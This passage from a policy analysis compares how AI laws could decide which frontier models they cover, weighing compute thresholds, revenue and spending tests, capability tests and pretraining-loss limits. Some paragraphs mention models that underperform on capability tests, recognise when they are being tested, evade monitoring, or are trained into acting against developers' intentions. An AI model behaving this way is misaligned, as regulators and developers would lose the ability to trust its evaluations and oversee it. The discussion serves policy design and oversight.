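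Hooker recommended that any compute thresholds adjust to the models being released and that governments combine compute with other measures in an index. Heim and Koessler also want thresholds to change over time. Hooker disagrees with them mainly about how much a law should depend on a single number.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold for the United States since June 2026. 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026) describes an essay by Amodei calling for compulsory regulation of leading AI companies, with criteria of 10^25 FLOP, $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reports that a federal bill Anthropic later circulated, last edited on 29 September, has a 10^25 FLOP threshold and a $500 million revenue test.

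Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would reduce late triggers. It would cover any of Anthropic's own 2026 models that took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train, which the state laws leave out, but DeepSeek-V3 would still be exempt. At the efficiency rates discussed earlier, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take only 10^25 after 15 months to about three years, so new models with that capability could again fall below the threshold. The lower threshold would also add early triggers. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, so a new model no better than GPT-4 could be covered if its developer used old methods.

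David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the threshold is too low. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." On 30 November, he argued that the costs would fall more heavily on smaller firms, which could help large laboratories compete against them. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports those remarks and puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

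The hundredfold gap makes 10^25 look further from the frontier than it is. According to Kaplan, some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. But Sacks is right that start-ups will reach the threshold, because a run of 10^25 FLOP now costs only about $3.5 million on the price trend that Heim and Koessler cite.

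Whether the bill would regulate those start-ups depends on how its two tests combine. The table applies them to five imaginary companies.

| Company | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Covered if both tests must be met | Covered if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | No | Yes |
| Established AI developer | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |
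| Rich laboratory with no product | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | None | No | Yes |
| Retailer that trains its own shopping assistant | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $800 million | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer that only fine-tunes small models | 10^22 FLOP | $800 million | No | Yes |

If a company must meet both tests, the start-up is exempt until it earns $500 million a year, and Sacks's objection mostly fails. The objection is correct if meeting either test is enough. The summary in 新浪科技 joins the June criteria with "or", but it also says they target leading companies, which fits better with requiring both. The state laws impose their heavier duties only on companies that meet both tests.

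Even a double test would cover the retailer with the shopping assistant, which partly supports Sacks's remark about Silicon Valley. Counting only revenue from AI would probably exempt the retailer. A revenue test would also miss the rich laboratory, whose model may be the most dangerous of the five. Accepting $1 billion of research spending in place of revenue would cover that laboratory if it spent at least that much.

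### A threshold tied to the largest run

Lawmakers could instead define the threshold as a share of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning counted models using a threshold of a tenth of the largest run and found that the number covered each year stayed fairly steady. A company whose models fall far behind would no longer be covered, without any change in the law.

This option reduces early triggers but makes late ones much worse for any particular capability. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26, and a model needs exactly 10^26 to gain a serious hacking skill. A year later, the largest run has grown fourfold and the threshold has risen with it to 4 × 10^26. If efficiency has improved sixfold, the hacking skill now needs only 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold that initially matched it is 24 times too high.

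Even new dangers could appear below a relative threshold. On the 10^27 estimate, a tenth of the largest run is 10^26, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. This weakens a possible defense of the relative threshold, which is that it is meant for new dangers, which the leading models should show first, while governments handle known dangers separately, perhaps with a fixed threshold or direct tests.

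Developers would also need to know the size of a rival's largest run, which is usually secret and, as Nesov's revised estimates showed, hard to guess from outside. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish a threshold once a year. It would have to prevent one unusually large run from raising the threshold for everyone, perhaps by using the average of the five largest runs.

### Regulating the company

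The policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate companies instead of models. It might cover a company that, for example, spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company's duties would then apply to its conduct as a whole, including its security and how its staff use unreleased models.

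This would remove many of the late triggers. The duties would already apply when a model gained a capability, whether the capability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation, and even if the company had spread its compute over ten models. In the Hugging Face breach, nobody would need to know the training compute of OpenAI's two models to decide whether the company was covered.

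The obvious objection is that a smaller company can also build a dangerous model. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, $1 billion would pay for about 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Staff and failed experiments take up much of a real budget, but a company could still train such a model while spending far less than $1 billion a year. Distillation makes this easier. The usual reply, made by Pilz, Heim and Brown, is that the largest developers will develop dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments time to prepare. This is more convincing for capabilities that those developers disclose promptly.

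Under a spending test, large companies could face duties before any of their models was dangerous. Lawmakers could limit this burden by giving every covered company light duties and attaching heavier ones to particular models. A company might also try to stay under the spending threshold by relabelling research or moving it into a subsidiary, so the law would have to count related companies' spending together.

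Regulators would also need something to inspect under company-level rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. These measures could show that a company's models were about to improve faster, which would be a reason to test them sooner, but they wouldn't identify a model that can help make a weapon.

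### Measuring the capability itself

When Newsom questioned compute thresholds in 2024, one alternative was to judge a system's actual risks regardless of its compute. In principle, this removes both kinds of error. A good test of hacking ability would flag Alder's model and clear Birch's.

Its main weakness is that the result may come too late for security precautions, as Heim and Koessler point out. A developer can forecast a score, but a law can't easily impose duties based on an uncertain forecast.

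A general capability index is easier to apply than a separate test for each danger, but it can't reliably show which side of a legal line a model is on when its score is close to that line. If scores on Anthropic's index are as uncertain as Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a line at 140 would leave the status of every model between about 136 and 144 uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4.5 all fall in that range. The index could also give the same score to a model that is good at hacking and one that is good at writing essays.

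Capability tests are easier to game than a compute count, since a developer can train a model to do badly on them or put little effort into drawing out its ability. Outside evaluators can counter this by fine-tuning the model themselves and seeing how quickly the skill returns, but they need time and deep access to the model.

Testing everyone would cost less than it first appears, at least in the first stage. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the short hacking test described earlier would use about $14 of computing. The actual cost would be higher because chips run less efficiently when a model is generating text, but most start-ups could afford it. A law could therefore require cheap tests for many models and full evaluations only for those that score high, though this would work much better for hacking than for biology.

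### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's November 2026 essay, which recommended pretraining loss as a shared measure, also proposes limits on development (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree not to cross a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

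Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki also expects models to become harder to audit and better at recognising tests. This is a reason to prefer a measure that doesn't depend on how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

Better pretraining methods also lower loss, but a compute count doesn't capture them. For this reason, METR called loss "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase. A loss limit would treat the imaginary companies Alder and Cedar alike, since they reached the same loss with different amounts of compute.

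A developer can forecast its loss from smaller runs and follow it during training, without waiting for the finished model. The developer may still get little warning. If its loss is 0.75 and falls by 0.156 a year, the recent rate Cotra and Denain estimated for OpenAI, the loss will reach 0.70 in about four months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, that would take more than two years.

#### The same text, different tokens

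Companies would have to measure loss the same way before they could share a limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-word text into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 per token, and another divides it into 1,800 tokens with an average loss of 0.65. Both models have the same total loss on the text, 1,170.

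1,300 × 0.90 = 1,170 = 1,800 × 0.65

Both models predict the whole text equally well, but only the second is below a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference. The companies would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a neutral third party could provide one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, AI Futures Project, 2026).

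#### Kaplan's objections

In 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but raises three objections to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would stop GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. A loss limit would thus avoid some late triggers caused by efficient pretraining but introduce others caused by post-training.

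The second objection is that a developer can make its model's loss look worse, at almost no cost, without weakening the model. Skipping the final cooldown might be one way. In the experiment described earlier, models without a cooldown did slightly better after fine-tuning, although their losses were higher by several times Pachocki's window of 0.02. Those losses come from different text, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

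Larsen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss, because it gives any text containing that letter a probability of zero. They think auditors would notice anything so crude by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to recover hidden ability. Subtler cases would be harder to judge, because a company might have honest reasons to change how it divides text into tokens or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

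Kaplan's third objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model act against its developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

This objection is weaker if lawmakers use loss only to decide which models need tests. A developer that crossed the line would have to submit a report and have its model evaluated, but it would not have to stop. It would therefore have much less reason to change its methods and less reason to manipulate the loss figure.

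#### What happens when a limit is lifted

A limit that stops development also creates a problem that Larsen and colleagues call overhang. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that their company could not fully use. If efficiency improved sixfold a year during a six-month halt, a company could resume with methods about 2.4 times as efficient and catch up quickly. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods.

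They still support a loss limit, as long as a neutral party judges compliance. The halt would be a mistake only if a later burst of progress did more harm than the delay did good, and governments might lift a limit gradually. They don't think a loss limit would be enough by itself, because existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would prefer a limit that also restrained progress in training methods.

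### Several measures at once

Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss together with a finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would catch reasoning models that a loss limit misses. It would also make manipulation harder, because a company would have to distort several figures in a consistent way. But all three added measures require testing a model that already exists.

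Someone would still have to decide how to combine the measures. Suppose each of the four flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough, the rule catches almost every dangerous model but also about 19% of harmless ones. If all four flags are required, it catches almost no harmless models but misses about a third of the dangerous ones. Real measures would share some errors, so the figures would be less extreme, but the choice between an early and a late trigger would remain.

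### What California and Congress are considering

California's recommendations of November 2026 focus on companies and activities, and the official summary names no compute threshold. According to the Governor of California, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

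Testing during training could reveal a capability long before California's present transparency report is due. A rule for all AI companies would also cover models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Transformer warns of the burden on start-ups, which would depend on details that lawmakers still have to settle. A baseline standard could require only that companies keep a model secure and run a few automated tests. If it required a full outside evaluation of every model, the state would again need some way to limit which models it covers.

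The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's draft. Both would have outside evaluators assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, but only the FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a licence. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it was dangerous. The court's order could halt the model for 45 days, according to Rijo.

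Both bills would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so Anthropic's draft would replace three state thresholds of 10^26 FLOP with a federal one of 10^25. Hashim calls the draft "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. If the threshold were equally rigid, it would go out of date like the state thresholds, and the states could not correct it. After the draft leaked, Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was not precise enough and would change.

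### How the options compare

The table rates each option on whether a developer can know its result before training, how hard it is to game, how well it tracks capability, and whether it spares small developers.

| Option | Known before training | Hard to game | Tracks capability | Spares small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Mostly | Less well each year | Yes, for now |
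| Compute threshold that a regulator updates | Yes, with enough notice | Mostly | Better, if updates are quick | Yes if it rises, less so if it falls |
| 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Yes | Mostly | Better than 10^26, for one to three years | Yes, if a company must meet both tests |
| A tenth of the largest run | Only if a regulator publishes the figure | Mostly, but one huge run can raise it | Poorly for known dangers | Yes |
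| Company's spending on AI | Yes | Partly; related companies must count together | Loosely | Yes |
| Capability tests or an index | No, though forecasts help | Partly; evaluators need deep access | Best, if the test fits the danger | Only if the first tests are cheap |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly, from smaller runs | No | Well for pretraining, poorly for post-training | Yes, near the present frontier |
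| Loss, capability, evasion and research speed together | Only in part | More than loss alone | Well | Depends on who must run the tests |
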